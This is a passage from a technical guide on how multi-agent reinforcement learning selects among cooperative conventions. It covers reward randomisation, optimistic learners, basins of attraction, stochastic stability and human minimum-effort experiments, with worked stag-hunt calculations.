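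She also needs to know how many different conventions her runs have found. For cooperative tasks, Garrido-Merchán recommends cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs. Agents that score well in their own teams but badly with one another have probably learned different conventions. A poor cross-play score doesn't show which convention is better, since two groups that drive on opposite sides of the road would also score badly together, even though their conventions are equally good.

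### Training on altered rewards

Restarts almost never succeed if the penalty for a failed attempt to cooperate is large enough. Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, proved a limit on how often restarts succeed in a stag hunt. Two stag hunters earn *a* each and two hare hunters earn *d* each. If the hunters choose differently, the one who hunts hare earns *b* and the one who hunts stag earns *c*.

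Suppose the partner hunts stag with probability θ. Stag is the better choice if (*a* − *b*)θ exceeds (*d* − *c*)(1 − θ). If ε stands for (*a* − *b*)/(*d* − *c*), this means that θ must be above 1/(1 + ε). When both agents start below that threshold, both move towards hare and never turn back. At least one must therefore start above it. With starting probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the chance of this is:

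1 − 1/(1 + ε)²

This is only an upper bound, because one agent above the threshold may not be enough. If both agents learn at the same rate in very small steps, they reach stag only when their starting probabilities add up to more than twice the threshold. The table shows both figures for *a* = 4, *b* = 3 and *d* = 1:

| Payoff to a lone stag hunter (*c*) | Threshold | Upper bound on success | Success with small, equal steps |
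|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.857 | 27% | 4.1% |
| −20 | 0.955 | 8.9% | 0.41% |
| −50 | 0.981 | 3.8% | 0.07% |
| −100 | 0.990 | 2.0% | 0.02% |

For a 95 per cent chance of finding stag, a developer would need 72 restarts when *c* is −5 and about 15,600 when it is −100. Tang and colleagues ran PPO, a widely used policy-gradient algorithm, ten times on each of these games. It rarely reached stag, and did so less often as the penalty grew.

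Their remedy is to change the payoffs during the search. They draw new values for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* at random between −1 and 1, train the agents on the altered game, and then score the resulting policies in the original one. Two agents that have learned to hunt stag will earn 4 each in the original game. They prove in their second theorem that *N* such draws find the stag equilibrium with probability at least 1 − 0.6^*N*.

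We can approximate this figure by dividing the altered games into four equally likely types. In the first, stag is better whatever the partner does, so the agents always learn it. In the second, hare is always better. The third consists of coordination games in which matching is best, and by symmetry the agents reach stag in half of them. In the fourth, each agent does best by doing the opposite of its partner, so they don't both end up hunting stag. The chance of success is therefore 1/4 + 1/8, or 3/8 per draw, which makes the chance of failure 0.625 rather than 0.6. This slightly weakens the theorem but makes little practical difference, since a 95 per cent chance of success takes seven draws instead of six. The number of draws doesn't depend on the penalty in the original game, so seven draws are as effective as 15,600 restarts when *c* is −100.

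A policy that was stable under altered rewards may not be stable under the real ones. Tang and colleagues therefore take the best policies from the search and continue training them in the original game. This fine-tuning is also a rough test of stability, because agents that can earn more by abandoning the new convention will tend to do so. Before fine-tuning, they keep the policies fixed and train only the network that estimates future rewards on the original game. Otherwise its estimates would still reflect the altered rewards and could mislead the policy updates.

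### Monsters and Agar.io

Larger games have no payoff table to alter, so Tang and colleagues describe the reward as a weighted sum of a few features and draw the weights at random. One of their games, Monster-Hunt, takes place on a five-by-five grid with two agents, two apples and a monster that chases the nearest agent. An apple is worth 2 points. If the agents meet the monster together, each gets 5, but an agent that meets it alone loses 2. The three weights in the original game are therefore 5, 2 and −2.

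Some of the altered rewards made apples worthless and removed the penalty for meeting the monster alone, so the agents could pursue it without risk. In some runs they learned to stand together on one square and wait for it. After fine-tuning in the original game, they found each other first and then went to meet the monster together, which was more efficient than waiting. The full procedure always reached this strategy. All six alternatives, which included shared rewards, several exploration methods and an equal number of parallel runs on the original reward, earned clearly less.

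In a second grid game, two agents earn a point each time they step together onto a lit square, and the penalty for breaking off alone grows with every step they have taken together. With the penalty removed, they learned the best strategy without fine-tuning.

The researchers also used a simplified version of the online game Agar.io, in which cells grow by eating smaller ones. Two learning agents catch their prey faster if they surround it, but they have to stay close together, and then the larger can eat the smaller. In the standard version, an agent loses points when it loses mass. In the "aggressive" version it doesn't. These are average rewards over three training runs:

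| Method | Standard version | Aggressive version |
|---|---|---|
| Parallel runs on the original reward | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Bonus for exploring unfamiliar states | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| Best policy from altered rewards | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| The same policy after fine-tuning | 4.3 | 8.9 |

The standard deviations are between 0.2 and 0.5. With only three runs, the improvement from 3.8 to 4.3 in the standard version is weak evidence, but the one from 3.3 to 8.9 is too large to dismiss.

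The best agents in the aggressive version hunted together and also took turns splitting off part of their own mass for the partner to eat. The eater scored points and the other agent lost none, so they could repeat this indefinitely. This was a much better convention by the game's rules, but a developer who wanted her agents to catch prey would have discovered a fault in her reward. She should therefore watch what a candidate does before she adopts it.

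Another altered reward led the smaller agent to wait in a corner until its partner ate it. Tang and colleagues report the reward of only one agent, because the equilibria they found were symmetric. A developer whose search produces strategies like this one has to measure every agent's payoff.

### When the reward has no useful parts

Reward randomisation depends on having features whose weights affect how risky cooperation is. If the only reward is 1 for finishing a task and 0 for failing, there is a single weight to vary, and Tang and colleagues note that scaling a reward doesn't change the best policy. A developer could draw a thousand positive weights and train on effectively the same game each time.

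The warehouse robots have this problem because their only reward is for collecting a parcel. The developer could add a feature that rewards each robot for reaching the correct bay, whether or not its partner is there. Each robot would then learn to follow its own sensor, and the pair would collect 512 parcels when she returned them to the original reward. But by the time she thought of this feature, she would have more or less guessed the better convention.

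Having many features can also make useful draws rare. If a draw needs the right sign on each of ten weights, only about one in 1,000 will have it. Tang and colleagues kept the number of features small by choosing ones related to trust. In Agar.io they varied only the bonus for eating the other agent and how much the two agents shared their rewards. The success rate of 1 − 0.6^*N* holds for the two-by-two stag hunt, but a developer can't assume a similar rate for a reward that has dozens of terms or comes from another neural network.

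### Learning as though partners will cooperate

Another approach leaves the reward unchanged and changes what each agent expects of its partners. Christianos and colleagues designed an algorithm called Pareto Actor-Critic, in which each agent values an action by the payoff it would bring if all the others responded in the way best for that agent. In the stag hunt, each agent then values stag at 4 and hare at 3, whatever its partner is actually doing, so both shift towards stag from the beginning.

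The rule is sound in what Christianos and colleagues call no-conflict games, where the joint policies that are best for one agent are best for all, so a partner also benefits from doing what the agent expects. When interests differ, the rule can fail badly. Two agents who prefer different restaurants would each expect the other to give way, go to their own favourite and earn nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, each would expect its partner to cooperate and would defect to exploit this.

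In no-conflict games, Pareto Actor-Critic found the best equilibrium in all 21 two-by-two games on every seed, as well as in the penalty game and both versions of the climbing game. It also scored highest in Boulder Push, where two agents must push a boulder to the edge of a grid and lose points if one pushes alone. Its returns there were negative for the first half of training, but it kept trying joint pushes even though they had so far lost it points. A developer who stopped a run early because of poor scores would have missed the later improvement.

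An older algorithm, Friends Q-learning, makes the same optimistic assumption about partners but has no separate policy to settle ties. Optimism can lead agents away from a poor convention, but it doesn't help them agree on which good one to adopt. Friends Q-learning failed in the penalty game, which has two equally good equilibria, because in some evaluations the agents aimed for different ones and received the penalty of −100.

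Optimistic estimates can also be too high. In one version of Pareto Actor-Critic, the agents assumed that their partners would act ideally from the next step onwards. Its estimates rose well above the agents' actual rewards, and it finished with lower scores than versions that used a few steps of real rewards before making that assumption. The developer therefore can't use an optimistic estimate as a witness, and has to run the policy and measure its rewards.

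The method requires a lot of computation for large teams because it considers every combination of the other agents' actions. With ten agents and four actions each, an agent has 4⁹, or about 262,000, combinations to evaluate at every step. Christianos and colleagues offer a version that needs less computation because it adds up estimates for pairs of agents. They ran it with teams of seven and nine, but in tasks without a risky equilibrium. In the three-agent climbing game, agents using this version settled on a dominated equilibrium, probably because pairwise estimates can't represent a reward that three agents must earn together.

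### Degrees of optimism

*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* describes a method with adjustable optimism for agents that share a reward. Instead of taking the plain average of an action's possible rewards *r*, an agent uses the following value, where the average is over what its partners currently do:

(1/β) ln(average of e^(β*r*))

As β approaches zero, this becomes the plain average. A larger β gives more weight to good outcomes. In the climbing game, the row agent would value its actions as follows against a random partner:

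| Action | Plain average | β = 0.1 | β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −6.3 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| B | −7.7 | 0.2 | 2.6 |
| C | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.3 |

At β = 0.2, A becomes the most attractive action for both the row and column agents, despite the risk of losing 30. If both choose it, they earn 11. At β = 0.1, the row agent still prefers C, so a developer may have to try several values of β.

The paper tested the method on a small grid where the best meeting point carries a penalty of 10 if one agent strays. Ordinary learners spent most of their time at a safer, less rewarding point, while optimistic learners spent most of theirs at the best one. That experiment used exact values, but in a second one, two agents had to learn from experience to balance a ball on a table. The best optimistic setting averaged 169.2 over ten runs, and ordinary learning averaged 167.1. The ordinary runs had a standard deviation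 of 4.1, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

The paper also proves that, for deterministic policies, the points where optimistic learning can settle are exactly the Nash equilibria of the original game. The agents can therefore still settle at the poor equilibrium, and optimism only makes this less likely. For this reason, Garrido-Merchán classes such methods as ways of selecting an equilibrium rather than as improvements in learning. A better convention may still exist even if an optimistic search fails to find one.

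*The Price of Paranoia* (2026) reports a similar effect in a repeated stag hunt. A risk-seeking version of PPO kept hunting stag, a risk-averse version switched to hare, and ordinary PPO hunted stag about 63 per cent of the time. The opponent did not learn, and its behaviour changed at random from step to step. The result supports optimism as a way to keep cooperating with an erratic partner, but it provides little evidence about whether two learning agents would come to hunt stag together.

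### Listing every convention in a small game

If a game is small enough, a developer can examine every combination of actions. Wang and Sandholm designed an algorithm for two agents that each have *N* actions, don't know the payoffs and receive noisy rewards. Their guarantee covers games with exactly *N* conventions.

The agents first try joint actions at random until every estimated payoff is very likely to be within some margin *e* of the truth. They look for conventions in the estimated table and accept one only if each agent would lose more than 2*e* by deviating. If they find *N* conventions that pass, they stop. Otherwise they reduce *e*, collect more samples and try again. They also halve the permitted risk of error each time, which keeps the total below 2δ, where δ is the risk permitted in the first round. With probability at least 1 − 2δ, they identify every convention in the game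 and can discard those that are Pareto-dominated.

Wang and Sandholm prove that the number of samples grows no faster than a polynomial in *N*, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the margin the agents start with. In practice, the number depends heavily on the smallest loss from deviating. In their coin-splitting game, an agent that abandons the convention of opting out loses only 0.1. To detect this reliably, the agents need estimates accurate to about 0.02. If single payoffs vary over a range of 1 and the accepted risk is 5 per cent, the formula for payoff tables given earlier requires about 8,200 samples of each of the nine combinations, or 74,000 in all. If the loss were 0.01, the agents would need a hundred times as many.

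The stopping rule also limits where the algorithm applies. It works in the penalty game because that game has three actions and three conventions. The climbing game has three actions but only two conventions, so the agents would keep sampling forever. A developer can avoid this by stopping once the best reply to every action is clear by more than 2*e*, because she then knows where all the conventions are, however many there are.

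Wang and Sandholm then show how agents with different preferences can agree on one of the remaining conventions, even if neither can see the other's payoffs. A developer who controls both agents can skip this step and load the policies she wants.

Searching a complete list of policies has an advantage over every other search, because failing to find a better convention is then real evidence that none exists. But a task with many steps has far too many possible policies to list. With just 100 policies for each agent and the same accuracy as before, the developer would need about 170 million samples.

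### Why no method works for every game

*Complexity Results about Nash Equilibria* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2002) shows that the search can be hard even when the developer knows every payoff exactly and needs no samples. It is NP-hard to decide whether a game has an equilibrium in which every player earns at least a given amount, even if the game is symmetric and has only two players. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, though nobody has proved it. It is also NP-hard to decide whether an equilibrium reaches a given total payoff, whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists, or whether a game has more than one equilibrium.

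Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a game that closely resembles an audit. The puzzle has *n* variables, each either true or false, and a list of clauses such as "*x* is true or *y* is false". Solving it means deciding whether some assignment of values satisfies every clause. In the game, each player can name a variable, a variable with a value, or a clause, or can take a default action. If both take the default, each earns 0. A player who switches to another action while the other stays with the default gets −2, so the default is a convention.

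If an assignment satisfies every clause and each player names one of its *n* values at random, both earn 1 and neither can gain by doing anything else. If the assignment fails some clause, a player can earn 2 by naming that clause, so naming values at random is not an equilibrium. The other payoffs rule out every other possibility, so the default convention has a better alternative only if the puzzle has a solution. An auditor who could always tell quickly whether a better equilibrium exists could therefore solve any puzzle of this kind.

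The better equilibrium in this proof is not a convention, because both players have to randomise and either could switch to the default action without losing anything. Strict equilibria never involve randomising, so when there are few players and the payoff table is written out in full, a computer can find every convention by checking each cell. The problem becomes hard again in games with several stages, where the table would be far too large to write out. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that even deciding whether such a game has an equilibrium in which no player randomises is PSPACE-hard, which is at least as hard as NP-hard and probably harder.

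The questions about randomised equilibria also become harder with three or more players. Berthelsen and Hansen (2020) prove in *On the Computational Complexity of Decision Problems about Multi-Player Nash Equilibria* that deciding whether a Pareto-optimal equilibrium exists is as hard as deciding whether a given system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. Earlier work had shown the same for equilibria that give every player a certain payoff, and for equilibria that are not Pareto-optimal. These problems are hard partly because an equilibrium may require irrational probabilities, or fractions too long to write down.

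These results concern the worst case. If NP-hard problems have no fast algorithms, as is usually believed, nobody will build an audit tool that takes any game and quickly reports whether a better equilibrium exists. The question may still be easy for a particular trained system, since few real tasks have payoffs as contrived as those in the proof. A developer who finds a candidate equilibrium can also check it easily by measuring the payoffs and testing for deviations. It therefore makes sense to try several search methods that take little compute before concluding anything from a failure to find one.

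Some kinds of game are also much easier than the worst case. *On the Interplay between Social Welfare and Tractability of Equilibria* (Anagnostides and Sandholm, 2025) studies games in which a standard proof technique guarantees that every equilibrium earns close to the highest possible total payoff. In these games, certain simple learning algorithms come close to an equilibrium in a reasonable time, at least in the sense that nearly every player is making nearly a best reply. Games with very many players can qualify if no single player has much effect on the others. A developer whose agents face such a game has little need to search, because no equilibrium is much worse than the best outcome. The stag hunt doesn't qualify, since hunting hare is an equilibrium that earns only half the highest total.

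## Predicting which convention learning will select

While a search can show that a better convention exists, equilibrium-selection analysis shows which convention a learning rule tends to reach, sometimes before any training. If the rule favours a Pareto-dominated convention, further runs of the same training will mostly reproduce it, so the developer would do better to change the rule or the rewards. She can work out which convention the rule favours by hand in a small game, but with neural networks she usually has to estimate it from training runs.

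### Basins of attraction

An equilibrium's basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which learning leads to it. To map a basin, an analyst needs an exact model of learning, usually replicator dynamics, which comes from evolutionary biology. In this model, the probability that an agent chooses an action grows at a rate proportional to that probability multiplied by the difference between the action's payoff and the agent's current average payoff.

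Suppose one hunter in the stag hunt goes for the stag with probability *p* and the other with probability *q*. For the first hunter, stag earns 3*q* − 2 more than hare, so the rule becomes:

rate of change of *p* = *p*(1 − *p*)(3*q* − 2)

The second hunter follows the same rule with *p* and *q* exchanged. As before, if *p* and *q* start on the same side of 2/3, the hunters end at the equilibrium on that side. If they start on opposite sides, one rises while the other falls, and the outcome depends on which crosses 2/3 first.

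Panageas and Piliouras (2014), in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, solved this last case exactly by finding a quantity that never changes during learning. In the stag hunt it is the ratio of *p*²(1 − *p*) to *q*²(1 − *q*). The boundary between the basins runs through the mixed equilibrium, where *p* and *q* are both 2/3 and the ratio is 1, so the ratio must be 1 along the whole boundary. Solving for *q* gives:

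*q* = ½(1 − *p* + √(1 + 2*p* − 3*p*²))

A hunter whose partner starts at 0.5 must therefore start above 0.81 for the pair to end at stag. Hare's basin covers 73.6 per cent of all starting points and stag's covers the other 26.4 per cent. Panageas and Piliouras used slightly different payoffs, but the payoff differences between stag and hare are the same as here, so the basins are also the same.

Other learning rules give different basins for the same payoffs:

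| Learning rule | Starting points that lead to stag |
|---|---|
| Two agents, small gradient steps on the probabilities themselves | 22% |
| Two agents, replicator dynamics | 26% |
| Two agents, small gradient steps on a parameter that a logistic function turns into a probability | 30% |
| One large population that meets in random pairs | 33% |

The three two-agent rules push each hunter in the same direction at every point. They differ in how fast each hunter moves, which changes who crosses 2/3 first.

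These percentages treat every starting point as equally likely, but nearly all new neural networks start well inside hare's basin. A developer should therefore weight the starting points by how often her own initialisation produces them.

### The average price of anarchy

The price of anarchy depends only on the worst equilibrium, however unlikely learning is to reach it. Panageas and Piliouras propose an average price of anarchy, which weights each equilibrium by the size of its basin of attraction. In the stag hunt, the expected total payoff is 0.264 × 8 + 0.736 × 4, or about 5.05. The best total is 8, so the average price of anarchy is 1.58, while the price of anarchy is 2.

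The average price of anarchy can be far lower than the price of anarchy. In the earlier example of a stag worth 400 to each hunter, the price of anarchy is 200, but stag becomes the better choice once the partner hunts it with a probability of 0.5 per cent. The pair can end at hare only if at least one hunter starts with a lower probability of hunting stag, which happens in at most 1 per cent of cases. The average price of anarchy is therefore no more than about 1.01, so a developer has little reason to worry about the bad equilibrium.

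Panageas and Piliouras also study games in which two agents earn 1 each by matching on one action, *w* each by matching on the other, and nothing otherwise. The price of anarchy in these games has no upper limit, but the average price of anarchy never exceeds 1.21. For a star-shaped network of these games, with any number of agents around a central one, the average is at most 1.42.

This result does not hold in the stag hunt. Suppose a developer subtracts 3 from everything an agent earns when its partner hunts stag. Two stag hunters then earn 1 each, a hare hunter who meets a stag hunter earns nothing, and two hare hunters still earn 2 each. Stag still beats hare by 1 against a stag hunter, so the agents learn exactly as before and end at hare from the same 74 per cent of starting points. But hare is now the better convention, and the average price of anarchy is only 1.15.

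Learners respond to the difference in payoff between their own actions. The 3 points that an agent receives because its partner hunts stag don't depend on its own action, so they don't affect what it learns, even though they determine which convention is better.

The exact calculations require quantities that stay constant during learning, and nobody knows such quantities for deep networks. A developer can still estimate the average in the denominator for her own algorithm and initialisation by training populations from many independent starts and taking the mean of their final total payoffs. For games with many states, *Analyzing Best-Response Dynamics for Cooperation in Markov Potential Games* uses the price of anarchy to bound how far variants of policy gradient can fall below the best cooperation. Its guarantees cover agents that update one at a time, in games where a single function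 tracks every agent's gain from a change of policy.

### Rare mistakes and the long run

A basin describes learners that never act at random, but most training algorithms make agents explore. If enough agents depart from a convention at once, the others will follow. Two papers in *Econometrica* worked out the consequences. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) studies a finite population in which successful actions spread but random mutations never stop. *The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) introduces a model called adaptive play, in which players see only part of the history of play, make the best reply to what they saw, and occasionally err. When mistakes are very rare, the population in Young's model typically spends almost all its time at the stochastically stable equilibrium.

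Counting mistakes is enough to predict which convention learning will select in the stag hunt. If everyone hunts stag, a little over 1/3 of the population must err before hare becomes the best reply, while if everyone hunts hare, a little over 2/3 must err before stag becomes the best reply. When each mistake is unlikely and independent of the others, a switch from hare to stag is far rarer than the reverse, so the population spends most of its time at hare.

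Suppose every agent makes the best reply to what the whole population did in the previous round, except that it does the opposite in 10 per cent of rounds. The binomial distribution gives the average wait before the population leaves each convention:

| Agents | Mistakes needed to leave stag | Average wait | Mistakes needed to leave hare | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 78 rounds | 7 | 110,000 rounds |
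| 20 | 7 | 420 rounds | 14 | 4.6 billion rounds |
| 40 | 14 | 54,000 rounds | 27 | 3 × 10¹⁷ rounds |

With ten agents, the population spends 0.07 per cent of its time at stag. With 40, it still favours hare in the long run, but a population that begins at stag will probably stay there for thousands of rounds. A developer with a shorter training run learns more from the basins than from stochastic stability.

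Glenn Ellison showed in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination* (1993) that local interaction can greatly shorten the wait. Suppose 40 stag hunters stand in a ring and each responds only to its two neighbours. A hunter with one neighbour hunting hare in effect faces a partner who hunts stag half the time, so its best reply is hare. If two adjacent hunters switch to hare by mistake in the same round, both keep hunting hare, and their outer neighbours join them in the next round. Without further mistakes, all 40 are hunting hare 19 rounds later.

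At a 10 per cent error rate, at least one adjacent pair errs in about 31 per cent of rounds, so the ring can abandon stag within a few dozen rounds. When everyone responds to the whole population, this takes 54,000 rounds on average. The size of the ring hardly matters, because two adjacent mistakes are always enough. Stag can't spread this way, because a stag hunter at the edge of a group has one neighbour who hunts hare and does better by switching to hare. For agents that deal mainly with a few neighbours, long-run selection may happen well within a training run, and in this game it makes them worse off.

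The long waits in the table assume that agents explore independently. Agents that share a neural network also share its errors, and one bad update can change all of them together, so twenty simultaneous departures may be no less likely than one. A developer therefore shouldn't expect such long waits from copies of a single policy.

### Choosing among three conventions

With more than two conventions, comparing them in pairs can give the wrong answer. Suppose agents exchange messages in an old format, a new format or a bridge format that works with both. Each cell shows what the row agent earns:

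| | Partner: old | Partner: bridge | Partner: new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| **Bridge** | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| **New** | 0 | 6 | 9 |

All three formats are conventions, and the new one is payoff-dominant. If agents use only the new format and the bridge, the new format is also risk-dominant, because an agent that switches away while the other agents stay loses 3 from the new format and only 2 from the bridge.

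The analyst begins by calculating each convention's resistance to every other, which is the smallest share of the population that must err to make the switch. To move directly from one convention to another takes these shares:

| From | To old | To bridge | To new |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Old** | – | 11% | 67% |
| **Bridge** | 89% | – | 40% |
| **New** | 86% | 33% | – |

A population needs the fewest mistakes to leave the new format when agents err by using the old one. The bridge becomes the best reply after 33 per cent of agents make that mistake, whereas 60 per cent would have to err by using the bridge itself. A user of the new format earns nothing from a partner who uses the old one, while a bridge user still earns 6. With a third of the population on the old format, the new format earns 9 × 2/3, or 6, the same as the bridge, and any further mistake makes the bridge better.

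Next, the analyst draws a tree for each convention. A tree has one arrow out of each of the other conventions, and following the arrows always leads to the convention at the root. The sum of the resistances along its arrows is its cost. With three conventions, each root has three possible trees, and these are the cheapest:

| Root | Cheapest tree | Total resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Old | New → bridge → old | 33% + 89% = 122% |
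| Bridge | Old → bridge, new → bridge | 11% + 33% = 44% |
| New | Old → bridge → new | 11% + 40% = 51% |

The root of the tree that needs the fewest mistakes is stochastically stable, so the population spends most of its time using the bridge. The method works because the long-run share of time at each convention is proportional to a sum over the trees rooted there, where each tree contributes the product of its arrows' probabilities. A move that takes *k* mistakes has a probability roughly proportional to the error rate raised to the power *k*. As mistakes become rarer, the tree that needs the fewest in total outweighs all the others.

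Agents that use the bridge earn 8 each, although they could earn 9 with the new format. The population favours the bridge because the old format is available, even though it almost never settles on the old format itself. If a developer removed the old format from the agents' options, the resistance to moving from the new format to the bridge would rise from 33 to 60 per cent, and the population would favour the new format.

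The number of trees grows quickly, to a billion for ten conventions, but standard graph algorithms can find the one with the lowest total resistance without listing them all. Calculating the resistances is harder because it requires knowing every convention and how agents respond to every mixture of mistakes. A developer can calculate these from a payoff table but not from the weights of a neural network, though she could apply the method to a payoff table estimated by simulation.

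### When mistakes depend on the convention

Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, argue that stochastic stability gives a definite prediction because it assumes mistakes are about equally likely at every convention. They prove that if the rates can differ, suitable small rates can produce any long-run outcome that was possible without mistakes. In a game with several strict equilibria, an analyst could therefore select any of them by choosing the rates.

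In their example, two agents earn 8 each at one convention and 6 each at the other. Leaving the better convention takes mistakes by 2/5 of the population, and leaving the worse one takes 3/5, so equal error rates favour the worse convention. If agents instead err with probability ε near the worse convention and ε^*a* near the better one, learning in a large population selects the better convention when *a* is above 3/2. In the stag hunt, leaving stag takes mistakes by 1/3 of the population and leaving hare takes 2/3, so learning selects stag when *a* is above 2.

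Multiplying one error rate by a constant doesn't have this effect in the limit. But real error rates never reach zero, so a developer needs to know what happens at the rates her agents actually have. For the population of ten stag hunters, the waiting times are:

| Error rate at hare | Error rate at stag | Average rounds before leaving hare | Average rounds before leaving stag | Time spent at stag |
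|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 110,000 | 78 | 0.07% |
| 10% | 1% | 110,000 | 500,000 | 82% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10⁹ | 0.6% |
| 1% | 0.01% | 9 × 10¹¹ | 5 × 10¹³ | 98% |

In the second row, agents err a tenth as often at stag as at hare, and they spend most of their time at stag. In the third row, the ratio is the same but both error rates are lower, and agents again spend most of their time at hare. So a limit theorem can give the wrong prediction for agents that explore as much as most do in training.

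Bergin and Lipman conclude that a prediction requires a model of why mistakes happen. They suggest that agents may experiment less when their payoffs are high, make more errors in complicated situations, or avoid the mistakes that would lower their payoffs most. They don't say which error rates are realistic.

For trained agents, the developer can often answer the question because she chose the exploration rule. If agents pick a random action in a fixed share of rounds, the error rate is the same at every convention and the original prediction holds. Many algorithms instead make an action less likely the more payoff an agent would lose by taking it. A hare hunter loses more by deviating alone than a stag hunter does, so such agents err less often at hare, which strengthens its advantage. Under logit choice, a common version of this rule, the population's resistance to leaving hare is four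 times its resistance to leaving stag, compared with twice under a constant error rate.

When she can't derive the rates, she can measure them by placing agents in each convention and counting how often they depart from it. Very low rates take many rounds to measure, because zero departures in 1,000 rounds would still be compatible with a rate of 0.3 per cent.

### Copying whoever earned most

The prediction can also change if agents learn by imitation instead of playing best replies. In *Efficient Equilibrium Selection in Evolutionary Games with Random Matching* (1996), Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo studied agents that meet in random pairs and then adopt the action with the highest average payoff in the population. In their model, the population settles on the payoff-dominant equilibrium.

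Suppose 40 agents all hunt hare and two switch to stag by mistake. If those two happen to meet, they earn 4 each while everyone else earns 2, and the whole population copies them. Now suppose all 40 hunt stag. Hare does better on average only if more than a fifth of the agents switch to it and each meets a stag hunter. With nine such agents, hare earns 3 and stag averages about 2.8. The population therefore needs nine mistakes to leave stag but only two and a lucky meeting to leave hare.

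When nearly everyone in a stag hunt hunts hare, best-reply learners hunt hare too, because a stag hunter would earn very little on average against that population. Imitators may instead copy two stag hunters who happened to be paired and earned the higher payoff. A developer can get a similar effect by scoring pairs of agents and copying the highest-scoring policies into the rest of the population.

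Copying high scores can be harmful in other games. In a prisoner's dilemma, a lone defector among cooperators earns 5 while the others earn about 3, so imitation would spread defection. With noisy rewards, a policy may also score highest by chance. The argument also relies on two agents finding the better action together, which is easy when there are two actions but very unlikely when stag hunting takes a long sequence of steps that neither agent has learned.

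### People in minimum-effort games

Experiments with people show the same tension between safe and rewarding conventions, and how strongly it depends on group size. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil reported the best-known ones in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Each player chose an effort level from 1 to 7 and earned, in dollars:

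0.60 + 0.20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.10 × (own effort)

Each player earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. All seven effort levels are conventions, because effort above the group's minimum is wasted and effort below it lowers the minimum. A player who chooses 7 in a group whose minimum is 1 earns only $0.10.

Seven groups of 14 to 16 people played the game for ten rounds. In the first round, 31 per cent of players chose 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. The minimum had fallen to 1 in every group by the fourth round, and it stayed there. By the tenth round, 72 per cent of players chose 1. But when the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached the best convention.

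A simple calculation shows why size matters. Suppose each of the other players independently chooses 7 with probability *q* and otherwise chooses 1. Effort 7 earns more than effort 1 only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half:

| Group size | Required probability that each other player chooses 7 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 50% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 15 | 95% |

Counting mistakes leads to the same prediction. In a group of 15, one player who drops to 1 makes 1 the best reply for everyone else, while a group at 1 can move directly to 7 only if 14 players switch together. In a pair, one switch is enough in either direction, so neither convention has an advantage. Repeated play probably helped the pairs, since a player could choose 7 for a round or two to show a partner what was possible. Players who changed partners every round didn't settle so clearly on the best outcome.

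The large groups reached the worst convention within a few rounds, too quickly for rare mistakes over a very long period to explain it. They seem to have started in that convention's basin of attraction. Their first choices varied widely, so the minimum was low, and the other players then adjusted to it. Artificial agents may not behave like these players, but they face the same incentives in a task where the weakest contribution sets everyone's reward. A developer who tests two agents on such a task and then deploys 15 has learned little about which convention the larger group will reach.

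### Rules designed to select better conventions

If the learning rule influences which convention wins, a developer can choose a rule for that purpose. One way is to change how agents value uncertain rewards. In *Entropic Risk-Sensitive Evolutionary Learning and Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games* (Mohammadi, Gao and Zhang, 2026), agents use the optimistic value formula given earlier, with a parameter β that is positive for risk-seeking agents and negative for risk-averse ones. This changes the share of stag hunters at which stag begins to look better than hare:

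| β | Share of stag hunters needed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 96% |
| 0 | 67% |
| 0.28 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 37% |
| 1 | 16% |

In a large population with a constant error rate, stag is stochastically stable if the required share is below one half, which happens when β is above about 0.28. Under logit choice, agents have to be more optimistic, with β above about 0.42.

Mohammadi and colleagues prove that every symmetric two-by-two coordination game has a switching point of this kind if one equilibrium has the higher payoff and the other has the better worst case. If one equilibrium has both advantages, learning selects it at every β in a large enough population. For games with more actions, they show that sufficiently risk-seeking agents select an equilibrium if its payoff is higher than any the other actions can give.

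In the matrix games analysed, the only uncertainty is which partner an agent will meet. In larger environments, a risk-seeking agent would also be drawn to gambles unrelated to its partners. The switching value also depends on the reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten lowers it from 0.28 to 0.028, so a developer can't assume that a setting from one task will work in another.

Another approach uses the state-dependent mistakes that Bergin and Lipman described. Wang and Wu (2026), in *How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion*, design agents that explore less when they expect to do well. Each agent holds a belief about how the others behave and plays close to a best reply for a long period, then tests the belief against what it observed. If the belief fails, the agent draws a new one at random. If the belief passes, the agent usually keeps it but still draws a new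 one with probability ξ^V, where ξ is a small number and V is the agent's expected payoff.

If ξ is 0.1 and the expected values are the stag hunt's payoffs, a hare hunter explores with probability 0.1², or once in 100 tests, and a stag hunter with probability 0.1⁴, or once in 10,000. One agent's exploration alone can unsettle the pair, because its new behaviour contradicts its partner's beliefs. The pair therefore leaves stag far less often than hare.

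The agent with the lowest expected payoff is the most likely to explore, so the rule selects the approximate equilibrium that gives the worst-off agent the most. In the earlier meeting-place game, the agents would settle on Centre, where each earns 2, because the worse-off agent at North or South earns only 1. The designer can change this by giving agents different exploration rules. If the second agent's formula multiplies its expected payoff by five, North gives both agents a score of 5, while the lowest scores at Centre and South are 2 and 1. The pair would then settle on North, which favours the first agent.

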